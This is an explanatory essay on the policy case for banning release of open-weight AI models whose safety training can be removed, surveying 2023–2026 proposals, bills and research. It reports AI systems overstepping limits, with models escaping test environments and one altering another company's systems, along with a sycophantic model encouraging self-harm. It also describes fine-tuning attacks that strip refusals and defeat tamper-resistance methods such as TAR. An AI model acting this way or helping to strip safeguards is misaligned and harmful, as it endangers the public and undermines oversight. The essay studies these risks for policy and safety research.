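# Banning open-weight release of capable AI models when their safety training can be removed

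## What open-weight release is, and why a ban is proposed as a fallback

An open-weight AI model has weights that anyone may download, run and modify. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine how it turns an input into an output. Anyone with the weights and enough computing hardware can run the model without the developer's help or knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight models. The weights of a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, stay on servers that the developer or a hosting company controls. Users send requests to those servers and get answers.

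Open-weight models are usually not open source in the traditional sense, although people often call them that. Traditional open source includes the training data and code, which most developers withhold, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary*. The difference matters little for the risks discussed here, because having the weights is enough to change what a model does.

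Developers usually change an open-weight model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on new examples at a small fraction of the original cost. A hospital might fine-tune a model on clinical notes so that it handles medical language better. Fine-tuning can also weaken a safety disposition, which is a trained tendency to refuse or resist certain uses, such as helping to build a bioweapon, whatever the user instructs.

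Some researchers and lawyers want the law to require certain safety dispositions in every capable model. Open weights make this difficult because a developer can comply in full, publish the weights, and then have no control over whether others remove those dispositions. A release ban is therefore proposed as a fallback. It would prohibit publishing the weights of models above some level of capability, but it need not stop anyone from building those models or offering them as a service.

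### What a developer can still do after release

The developer of a closed model can monitor requests for patterns of misuse, filter inputs and outputs, check who its customers are and close their accounts. It can also withdraw a faulty version. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then went back to the previous version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) compares that episode with the release of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. If testers had found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it could not have changed the copies already on other people's machines.

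Fixes to an open-weight model work only if the people running it install them. Users can easily switch off filters that the developer ships with the weights. Developers also lose most of their ability to monitor use. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint work of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that developers can no longer observe deployments or trace misuse to its source. They can still watch for altered versions on public hosting sites, or embed a fingerprint that helps identify models derived from the original, though fingerprints are harder to sustain once the weights are public.

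Licences are not a sufficient safeguard either. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but according to Özcan and colleagues, its models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes.

Customers have also overridden the safety training of closed models, using the fine-tuning services that many companies offer. But the company can inspect the training examples and cut off the customer's access afterwards. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes serious hardware and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect direct misuse of them to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. This reduces the risk only somewhat, since one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the result for others to use.

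### Why anyone would mandate a disposition

A mandated disposition is a safety disposition that a law, standard or agreement requires every developer to build into its models. Developers already choose to train their models to refuse some requests. A mandate would make this uniform across developers, and the need for uniformity is clearest in the case of a coup.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could make it easier for a small group to seize power unlawfully. Such groups have always needed the cooperation of many other people, from soldiers to civil servants, any of whom may refuse. If AI systems take over enough of this work, a small group could do without those people. One remedy is to train AI models to refuse as well, so that a model will write tax software for a ministry but will not help its minister suspend an election.

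In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) generalise the idea by contrasting two designs for AI agents, which they define as systems that can do computer-based work as competently as a human expert. A law-following agent serves its principal only within the law. An "AI henchman" breaks the law whenever that serves its principal, and holds back only when the principal might suffer the consequences, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit to avoid being stopped.

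In their example, a prison warden punishes a prisoner by forging a doctor's note so that the pharmacy withholds his medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. Under US law, the prisoner can sue the warden. If an AI agent did the same thing in the warden's place, the prisoner may have nobody to sue, on their analysis, because the agent is not a "person" under the relevant statute, the state is immune, and the staff were deceived. Fear of personal liability restrains human officials at least somewhat, but an agent has no such fear, so the restraint has to come from its design.

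The proposal is more modest than its name suggests. O'Keefe and colleagues do not ask agents to obey every law, and they would let an agent run some legal risk. They are confident that the proposal suits agents that exercise government power, but unsure whether it suits private ones. The details remain open. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) record more than forty scholars working on them, without claiming a consensus.

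O'Keefe and colleagues observe that there may well be a market for AI henchmen. A developer that declines to serve it leaves the business to one that will, which is the main reason to bind all developers rather than rely on scrupulous ones.

Another worry is that people could lose influence over economies and states without a coup, perhaps without any crime, and without anyone intending it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and states serve people tolerably well partly because they depend on people. Consumers account for around 70% of spending in the US economy, and for over a century about 60% of US output has gone to pay for labour. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. If AI does the work and taxes on AI profits fund the state, that reason weakens, and votes and consumer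 choices may not be enough to replace it. Competition adds to the problem because each firm or ministry that hands over more decisions to AI gains an edge on those that hold back.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes gradual scenarios like this one and notes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Even if the scenario is accepted, it only partly supports mandated dispositions. Kulveit and colleagues hold that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not sufficient, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. Obedience to existing law would not obviously help, since replacing an employee or automating a procurement decision is legal. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) points out that some acts are harmless when people do them but harmful when AI systems do them at superhuman speed or scale,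 and that laws written for people may miss these. A disposition aimed at gradual disempowerment would have to be something else, perhaps a tendency to keep human decision-makers informed and to decline to manipulate them, but its content is much less settled than that of a refusal to assist a coup.

### The fallback argument

Suppose a legislature has settled on a disposition and required it. The case for a release ban then runs as follows.

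1. Above some level of capability, it matters greatly whether a model has the disposition.
2. The mandate achieves its purpose only if it binds every copy.
3. Anyone who has the weights can remove the disposition.
4. Nobody can undo the publication of weights.
5. No measure short of a ban is enough.
6. Therefore the law should bar the publication of weights above that level of capability.

Different kinds of evidence apply to each step, and strong evidence for one can make it easy to overlook missing evidence for another.

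Tests of dangerous capability bear on the claim that a model's disposition matters above some level of capability, but only if the tester first tries to remove the safeguards. Tse and colleagues recommend judging an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves at release. Even a high score must be accompanied by evidence that the disposition prevented the capability from causing harm, and that the would-be wrongdoer had no equally good substitute.

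Whether the mandate must bind every copy depends on who might do the damage, how many copies they would need, and whether they would bother to alter them. Laboratory experiments can't settle this. The assumption that it must bind every copy deserves more scrutiny than it tends to get, because it looks false for some of the harms above. If the concern is lawless AI inside government, for instance, the law can require each agency to demonstrate that its AI agents are law-following before it deploys them, as O'Keefe and colleagues favour. Such a rule constrains the agency whether or not the weights are public, but it fails if the people running the government are themselves the danger.

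Researchers can test removability, by contrast, by fine-tuning a model and seeing whether the disposition survives, and so far the results favour the ban's advocates. Developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data, and some of the resulting gaps in knowledge have been fairly durable. But on the evidence that Casper and colleagues review, filtering does not give the same durability to simpler propensities such as refusing harmful requests. Refusing to assist a coup is one such propensity, and a useful model needs the knowledge it would have to withhold, about how ministries and armies work.

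The least disputed step in the argument is that publishing a model's weights cannot be undone, because people who have downloaded the files can keep copying and sharing them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats this as a reason why misuse of open-weight models is a shared international concern. The only qualification is that developers can affect how fast a model spreads and how long it stays in use. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* observes that halting downloads can still slow a model's spread, and that a safer successor can make it obsolete sooner.

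The remaining claim, that nothing less than a ban will do, needs the most proof and requires comparing a ban with other policies. Developers could release models in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3. Vetted security partners tested it first, then Z.AI offered access through a service, and it released the weights only after safety evaluations. Developers could also restrict downloads to approved users. Lawmakers could place duties on those who deploy or use a model, or require AI chips to run only certified agents, two options that O'Keefe and colleagues discuss. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic accepted that open weights are hard to guard and impossible to withdraw, but it opposed banning them and asked for mandatory safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. Advocates of a ban have to show that these measures would be inadequate even in combination. Staged release,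 for example, may catch a dangerous model before publication, but it does nothing to preserve the disposition once the weights are published.

Someone could also accept all five premises and still reject the ban. None of the premises addresses how a ban would harm the researchers, firms and public bodies that rely on open weights, or whether a developer in another country would soon publish an equivalent model.

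### One altered copy, or very many

The argument for a ban differs depending on which harm the ban is supposed to prevent. In one case, a single actor causes a catastrophe with one altered copy, for instance by using it to develop a pathogen. In the other, many ordinary deployers use altered copies for ordinary purposes, and humans gradually lose collective control.

To prevent a catastrophe that a single person could cause, a mandate would have to keep the disposition in nearly every copy. Suppose a million people have a model, and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of using an altered copy to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. If each person were ten times less likely to do it, the chance would still be nearly 10%. These numbers are invented, and real users differ enormously, but the differences make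 a mandate less effective because the people who leave the disposition in place are mostly people who were never going to cause a catastrophe. A would-be attacker has every reason to remove it, or to download a version from which someone else already has. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that thousands of such versions are already available on Hugging Face, the main public repository for open models.

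Diffuse harm depends on how much of society's AI work is done by altered copies. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes gradual loss of control as the product of many agents interacting, rather than of any single agent or defining event. If altered copies do 5% of the work that society gives to AI, the disposition still governs the other 95%, and that may be most of what the mandate was for. A bank or a school district has little reason to spend money on removing a refusal to help with coups. The premise that every copy must comply is therefore too strong, and the ban's advocate needs to argue instead that altered copies would become common enough to matter.

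Altered models could become common without anyone intending it, for two reasons. First, Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to displace those who resist pressure to give AI more control. So if a disposition costs its users money, say because the model pauses for human approval where an altered rival does not, the share of altered models could grow from 5% to a majority. A refusal that almost no legitimate customer encounters would not create this pressure. Second, fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can erode safety training, as Tse and colleagues note, so a firm may lose the disposition without deciding to remove it. The evidence to look for is therefore how much the disposition costs a business, how many deployed models have been fine-tuned, and how many of those still behave as the mandate requires.

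Lesser measures are also more likely to work here. Banks and school districts can be located and have auditors and lawyers, so a duty to check that a fine-tuned model still has the disposition would reach most of them. It would be useless against someone planning an attack in secret. Tse and colleagues go further and leave systemic and loss-of-control risks out of their framework, because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes these risks worse than closed release does. Z.AI publishes open weights and has an interest in that conclusion. Still, the evidence is lacking, and anyone who defends a ban on grounds of gradual disempowerment has to supply it.

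A coup doesn't fit either case well. Like diffuse harm, it may need AI labour on a large scale, but one group directs all of it and has to alter the model only once before running as many copies as its hardware allows. Most downloaders lack that hardware. Those who have it are mainly states and large companies, some of which could train their own model or pressure a developer to supply one. A ban would close one of such a group's routes to a coup, but it could make another easier by concentrating access to AI. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar list exclusive access to the most capable systems among the things that make a coup possible, and O'Keefe and colleagues warn that strictly limiting who may possess powerful agents could create new risks.

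## The proposals, from tests for every model to outright bans

A release ban is one of the strictest policies, and most of the companies and writers in the 2026 public debate wanted something milder. A government worried about open weights has roughly six options.

| Policy | What triggers it | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | Nothing | Nobody, beyond existing law |
| Monitoring, with power to act later | Evidence that a risk has crossed a line set in advance | Officials at first, then developers and hosting sites |
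| The same pre-release tests for open and closed models | Capability or training compute above a floor | Developers of capable models |
| A ban on models that fail | A bad test result | Developers, hosting sites and cloud companies |
| A ban above a fixed capability level | Performance beyond that of a reference model | Anyone who would publish the weights |
| A ban by country of origin | The developer's nationality | Mainly domestic firms and agencies that use foreign models |

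In practice these policies overlap. A law that requires tests must specify what happens to a model that fails, and a power to act later is of little use unless someone has decided what would justify using it. The policies differ most in how much a government must learn about a model before restricting it. To enforce a ban based on origin, for example, it only needs to know who made the model.

### Earlier proposals, 2023 to 2025

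Elizabeth Seger and colleagues made an early case for withholding some models' weights in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), when the best open models were far weaker than today's. They argued that some future models would be too dangerous to open-source, at least initially, partly because users could disable the safeguards. They wanted a rigorous risk assessment before each release decision, and suggested that developers could provide many of the benefits of openness in other ways, such as by giving researchers controlled access.

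In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, advised against restricting open-weight releases at that time. NTIA's *Recommendations* found too little evidence about marginal risk to justify restrictions then or to rule them out permanently. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what existing models and other sources already make possible.

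NTIA proposed that officials choose indicators for each risk, set a threshold for each indicator and list possible responses in advance. Officials would monitor closed models to anticipate what open ones would soon do, and measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its arrival in an open one. If an indicator crossed its threshold, the government could restrict a model to hosted access or order platforms to keep its weights off their sites. NTIA wanted significant evidence before any such step because of the burden on open developers.

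This plan works only if the warning leaves enough time to act. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the cyber capabilities of leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind those of the best closed models (cited in Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Few legislatures can write and pass a law in that time, so "monitor now, restrict later" is feasible only if the legal power to restrict already exists when the warning comes.

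California tried to legislate sooner with SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. The bill covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train. It would have required developers to assess the risks of later modifications to their models and be able to shut down the copies they controlled. Open-source advocates objected that a developer cannot be responsible for what strangers do with published weights. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, arguing that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

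State legislators then moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly in response to that controversy, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Bills in California, New York and Michigan would have required major developers to publish their safety and security protocols. This requirement would not in itself restrict developers from releasing weights.

### The dispute of July 2026

Serious debate resumed when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* reports that it came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered several responses, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of distillation (training one model on another's outputs to reproduce its abilities cheaply).

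Officials mostly presented this as a matter of theft and fair competition, neither of which depends on whether users can remove a model's safeguards. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said the agency regards Chinese distillation as intellectual property theft. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese models should meet the same standards as American ones. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* pointed out that the United States had no detailed safety standards for its own models at the time.

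Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and 21 other companies and organisations responded on 24 July with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that the number of signatories grew to 235 and credits Microsoft with organising the letter. Axios calls it Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang's letter.

The signatories argue that open weights lower costs, increase competition and keep customers from depending on a single supplier. They accept that developers lose control of weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they oppose a ban, arguing that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparable models, and that a few closed models would become single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. They ask the government to give startups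 and researchers more computing power, fund shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

The signatories largely accept that publication cannot be undone, but they deny that this justifies a ban. They do not say how to tell when a restriction would no longer be premature. Many of them also have a commercial interest in the outcome, because they sell chips, host open models or build products on them.

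OpenAI and Google declined to sign at first, then added their names over the following weekend. OpenAI's position is unclear. A spokesperson told Axios that the company sees open source as part of "democratizing access", within a national framework it has not described. The spokesperson also said that Chinese progress was not an argument against openness, while the company warned against distillation.

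Anthropic never signed. On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied with the statement described earlier, which opposed a ban, asked for safety tests instead, and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He would exempt weaker models from the tests, which he said would have to be global to be effective. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, whether or not it publishes their weights. He is less afraid of misuse for cyberattacks or biological attacks, a risk that open weights may well increase. Anthropic also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and action against industrial-scale distillation.

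The reply also disputes the letter's claim about defence. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years. If so, giving attackers and defenders the same model would favour the attackers, at least in biology. Amodei wants tests to settle such questions before release.

Amodei's case against a ban is that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. This is a good objection to a ban by country of origin, but it does not apply to a ban on publication, which is meant to keep attackers from getting the weights.

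Critics suspected that tests would amount to a ban anyway. Mike Masnick, the editor of Techdirt, used the rest of the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) to accuse the company of wanting to ban everything that makes them good. The suspicion has some basis, because if testers find a dangerous capability in a closed model, its developer can add filters and monitoring and try again. The developer of an open-weight model has fewer fixes that would still work after release, so the same test could block open-weight models more often.

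David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, went further and accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, saying that it uses fear of AI to obtain rules that it can easily afford to follow and its competitors cannot. In August, Sacks said that a regulator would be a "DMV for AI", referring to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for their queues. He argued that models would wait for approval while Chinese developers carried on without the same constraints. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange.

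Amodei answered that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or small training budgets, or apply only to the most advanced models. Kahn agrees with Amodei on the general point, noting that San Francisco regulates restaurants heavily and still has more than 3,000 of them. Exemptions protect small firms from paperwork, but the competitor Sacks has in mind is a well-funded open-weight developer whose model is good enough to compete with Anthropic's, and exemptions would not help that developer.

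### What the US government has done since

The administration's first decision favoured open models. On 4 August, officials described a new testing framework to AI companies. Only the makers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking capabilities would voluntarily submit them for testing before release. Open models from American companies would be exempt, according to *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* (Ramkumar, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026).

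The exemption may not be permanent. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reported that the White House did not intend to publish the framework and that open-weight models might still face review if they later made a leap in capability. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders could not establish which models it covered. The evidence for the exemption is therefore still what unnamed people told reporters in August. Officials have not publicly reversed the exemption, but outsiders cannot check whether they still apply it.

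Chinese open models also appear to escape the review, since it covers closed American ones. Other restrictions have been limited. By 15 October the government had not put Chinese open-weight developers on the Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organisations it names. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes bans on government procurement, technical defences against distillation and support for American competitors instead of a general ban.

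On 12 July, Nathan Lambert, a researcher who writes about open models, predicted in *6 months to live for open models* (2026) that within six months the government would ban or indefinitely delay any open-weight model meaningfully more capable than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or GLM-5.2. The first two are closed American models and the third is an open Chinese one. Lambert expected this because open models would soon reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos, officials had already begun to intervene in releases of closed models, and open models lacked a rich company to lobby for them.

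The forecast's six months end in January 2027, and no ban had come by early December. The lobbying gap closed within two weeks, when Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta signed the letter. Z.AI has since published the weights of GLM-5.3, the successor to one of the three reference models, and Kimi K3 is also available. Whether either is "meaningfully" above the line is debatable, since Lambert named models but no test. A ban could still come after the six months are up. Hedlin reported in September that some AI safety experts expected one "before too long", and a review triggered by a leap in capability could produce one.

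More people have predicted a ban on open-weight models above a fixed level of capability than have called for one. Lambert thinks it would be a serious mistake, and argues that only a global agreement could limit how capable open models become. Hedlin also opposes a ban and wants the government to pay for safer open models. Under Hedlin's proposal, officials would set performance and safety criteria, then commit tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open-weight models met them. Agencies would favour those models in procurement, and closed laboratories would sell the right to distil from their own models.

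Hedlin's plan would give the government influence over open models without banning anything. But its safety benefit depends on guardrails that users cannot easily remove, and developers do not yet know how to make even a simple refusal that hard to remove. Until they do, the money might mainly fund more capable models with guardrails that are still easy to remove.

### Outlawing the models that fail

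Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, agrees with the industry that banning all open models would be a terrible idea, but thinks the industry's campaign went too far when it won open models an exemption from review. His *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (2026) proposes assessing open and closed models alike and banning those that fail.

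The case for testing every model begins with accidents that can happen without a malicious user. During a cybersecurity test, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's systems. Kimi K3 also escaped its test environment but did not break into anyone else's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, Muse Spark 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason to exempt it from the tests that suit its predecessor just because its weights will be public. This argument does not depend on whether safeguards can be removed, because many users will run the model as released.

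The tests are harder to justify as protection against people who alter models. MacCarthy acknowledges that people can remove an open model's guardrails, sometimes within minutes, and describes a demonstration by Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI. Yoon told an altered Chinese model that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and it answered. The objection is that testing the original model achieves little if attackers use altered ones.

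MacCarthy replies that fine-tuning and distillation can defeat the safeguards of closed models too, and that this is no reason to leave safeguards out. That is a fair point, but the developer of a closed model can still step in afterwards, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy. The best answer to the objection is the kind of test that Tse and colleagues recommend, with the safeguards removed first, so that a pass is evidence about the version an attacker would use.

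MacCarthy argues that a US ban could be enforced through the services people use to obtain and run large models, including Hugging Face and cloud companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Some people would still obtain outlawed weights, as some obtain illegal guns, but most firms would avoid them. Khawam (2026) similarly argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model's weights are published if the government applies them at the right chokepoints.

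The comparison with guns is imperfect because files are so easy to copy. Still, the largest models need hardware that few people own, so pressure on cloud companies would make those models harder to use. This would limit widespread everyday use more than it would hinder a capable attacker who already has the files and the machines. MacCarthy recognises that services outside US jurisdiction are the main gap, and would make access to the American market depend on passing the tests, partly to gain leverage in talks with China.

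### Published weights in the bills before Congress

Several bills would put some version of these policies into law, but they differ in how clearly they cover open weights. The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, covers them directly. It defines "deploy" to include releasing an open-source system, as well as any step by which a developer provides access to a system outside its own custody. A developer therefore could not avoid the definition by publishing only the weights and arguing that this is not truly open source.

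The proposed AI Risk Evaluation Act would apply to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have to join a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over weights, code and training data on request. Deploying a covered model without complying would bring a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. As that article describes the bill, a developer only has to take part in the programme to release a model, and could apparently publish it even after receiving an alarming report. The department would also propose a permanent system, which might include licences. In a favourable commentary, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) welcomes the deadline for that proposal.

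Three proposals from members of Congress in the second half of 2026 would have stronger consequences. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to a comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. Independent organisations would do the testing.
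- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside companies and require models to meet government standards. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties.
- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act also relies on independent testers but sets no binding federal safety standards. Under the version that Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, the government could already suspend a model's development or deployment, according to the newsletter Policy Gradients.

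Neither Hashim and colleagues' comparison nor the sponsors' announcement of the SAFE AI Act outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), mentions published weights. A power to block a "release" would naturally cover publishing them, but a power to block "deployment" might not, unless the bill defines the word as broadly as Hawley and Blumenthal do.

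Timing also matters more for open weights. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. An emergency order can shut down a hosted model, but once a model's weights are public, it can only stop further downloads and some hosting. During those 18 months, the law could therefore stop a dangerous open model only if officials happened to know about it before its release.

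The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The sponsors would need to specify in the text whether this liability covers altered copies. If it does, a developer that publishes weights would be liable for systems it cannot monitor or shut down, and might stop publishing them even without a ban. If it does not, publishing weights could become a way to avoid responsibility.

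Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. That month, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other advocacy groups asked senators for binding standards and mandatory independent tests of advanced models. Their letter (ARI, 2026) does not distinguish between open and closed models.

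Anthropic also drafted a bill, which would let the government block a launch that risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control (The Brussels Times, *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law*, 2026). After the draft leaked in October, Hashim argued that it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is now (*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, 2026). Anthropic then said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026).

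### Dangerous capabilities or removable safeguards

Nearly all of these proposals would restrict a model because of what it can do. Anthropic's draft is based on casualties and damage, the ban Lambert predicted would depend on a comparison with named rivals, and Hawley and Blumenthal use training compute as a stand-in for capability. The officials who considered restricting Chinese models complained mainly of distillation. Amodei says the weakness of safeguards on open models may raise the risk, and that tests should establish by how much. MacCarthy treats that weakness as an objection to answer. The older proposals came closer to restricting models because of it, since Seger and colleagues cited it as a reason to withhold weights and SB 1047 would have made developers assess later modifications.

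For some dangers, it makes little practical difference whether a law bans models for their dangerous capabilities or for their removable safeguards. A model that knows enough to help someone make a pathogen but reliably refuses might pass a test as released, then fail once testers have fine-tuned the refusal away. If a law requires testers to remove the safeguards first, a ban on models that fail is in effect a ban on dangerous models with removable safeguards, even if the law never mentions a safety disposition.

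Testing is less suited to a model's refusal to help with a coup. The tests that Amodei wants cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, and Anthropic's draft has a similar list. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes nearest to covering coups, because the incidents it would test for include serious erosion of civil liberties. But even a test designed for coups would distinguish poorly between models. The work that a small group would need from AI to carry out a coup is largely ordinary administration, such as drafting orders, scheduling staff and monitoring messages. Once testers had removed the refusal, almost any capable model could do this work, so almost every capable model would fail. A legislature that wants to restrict open weights because people can remove this refusal will have to write that reason into the law and explain why the restriction should not cover most of the models that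 businesses find useful.

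## Establishing that a safety disposition will not survive fine-tuning

If lawmakers ban a model's release because people can train away its safety disposition, they need a way to test for this. "Anyone can remove it" is too vague to test. Enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any safeguard in any model, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge, so the test should measure how much effort this takes and how useful the model still is afterwards.

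### What counts as not surviving

The tester first has to choose a particular disposition to test. Training that destroys a refusal to explain how to grow a pathogen might not destroy a refusal to help a minister cancel an election, so evidence about one is only indirect evidence about the other. The model must also have the disposition before fine-tuning. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) scored how fully and convincingly models answered harmful requests, from 0 to 1. Mistral-7B-Instruct scored 0.64 before anyone had altered it, so there was little refusal for fine-tuning to remove.

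The tester must also decide how strong an attacker to assume. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) call a safeguard durable if it cannot be removed by changing the weights, or is significantly harder to remove that way. They compare this with how safes are rated. A TL-15 label certifies that a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A comparable label for a model would state how much data, computing power and skill the attacker is assumed to have.

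How much loss counts as removal depends on the harm and on how the model is used. Suppose an altered model still refuses 90% of the time, and each attempt is independent. Someone who asks ten times has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of getting at least one answer. If a single answer could cause the harm, the disposition is more or less gone, though most of it remains for a bank whose staff never ask twice. The speed of the loss also matters. *TamperTest*, a framework for testing open-weight models, tracks behaviour throughout fine-tuning, which separates a safeguard that collapses at once from one that erodes slowly.

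Finally, the altered model has to remain capable. Hossain and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the model becomes more willing to comply with harmful requests and largely keeps its general abilities. In their experiments, the model's score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning could fall by no more than 10%. When they dropped this limit, one attack made Qwen3-8B more compliant but cut its score from 59% to 18%, leaving it not much help to a criminal.

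A workable definition would say that a safety disposition does not survive fine-tuning if an attacker with a stated amount of data, computing power and skill can push the model's refusal rate below a stated level while the model keeps at least 90% of its score on general tests. The numbers should depend on the harm. To prevent a catastrophe that one person could cause, lawmakers should assume a skilled and well-funded attacker. If the concern is gradual loss of control through millions of ordinary deployments, they should instead consider a company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents and isn't trying to remove its safety training.

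### Refusals under deliberate attack

*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) recounts that in 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's open-weight Llama-2 and OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten fine-tuning examples. On OpenAI's fine-tuning service, this cost less than $0.20.

Researchers then tried to build safeguards that would last longer. The best-known attempt is TAR, a training method introduced in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024). In each round of training, TAR simulates several steps of harmful fine-tuning, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of examples. It then measures how harmful the model has become and adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. Tamirisa and colleagues used TAR mainly to suppress knowledge relevant to weapons. They reported that it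 resisted up to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning in tests against 28 attacks, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was tractable.

Qi, Wei and colleagues reran three of those attacks on the published model with the original code, five times each, changing the random seed to vary the training by chance. Before any attack, the model scored about 25% on a four-option test of biology relevant to weapons, which is what guessing would achieve. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of the three attacks failed completely and the other raised the score to about 45%. In the reruns, each attack raised the score above 60% at least once, close to the model's score before the safeguard was added, so an attacker could succeed by trying a few more times. The original results fell within the range of the reruns.

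The attacks were also less varied than their number implied, because 20 of the 28 applied the same approach to the same dataset with different settings. The headline result was an average across all 28, but an attacker can keep whichever altered model works best.

Another experiment by Qi and colleagues suggests that TAR had hidden the knowledge rather than removed it. They fine-tuned the model on biology texts that it was never supposed to forget, and its weapons-related score largely recovered. If the knowledge had gone, training on other material should not have brought it back. They got a similar result with RepNoise, a different safeguard that had suppressed answers to harmful questions. Fine-tuning on a hundred harmless examples was enough to bring many of those answers back.

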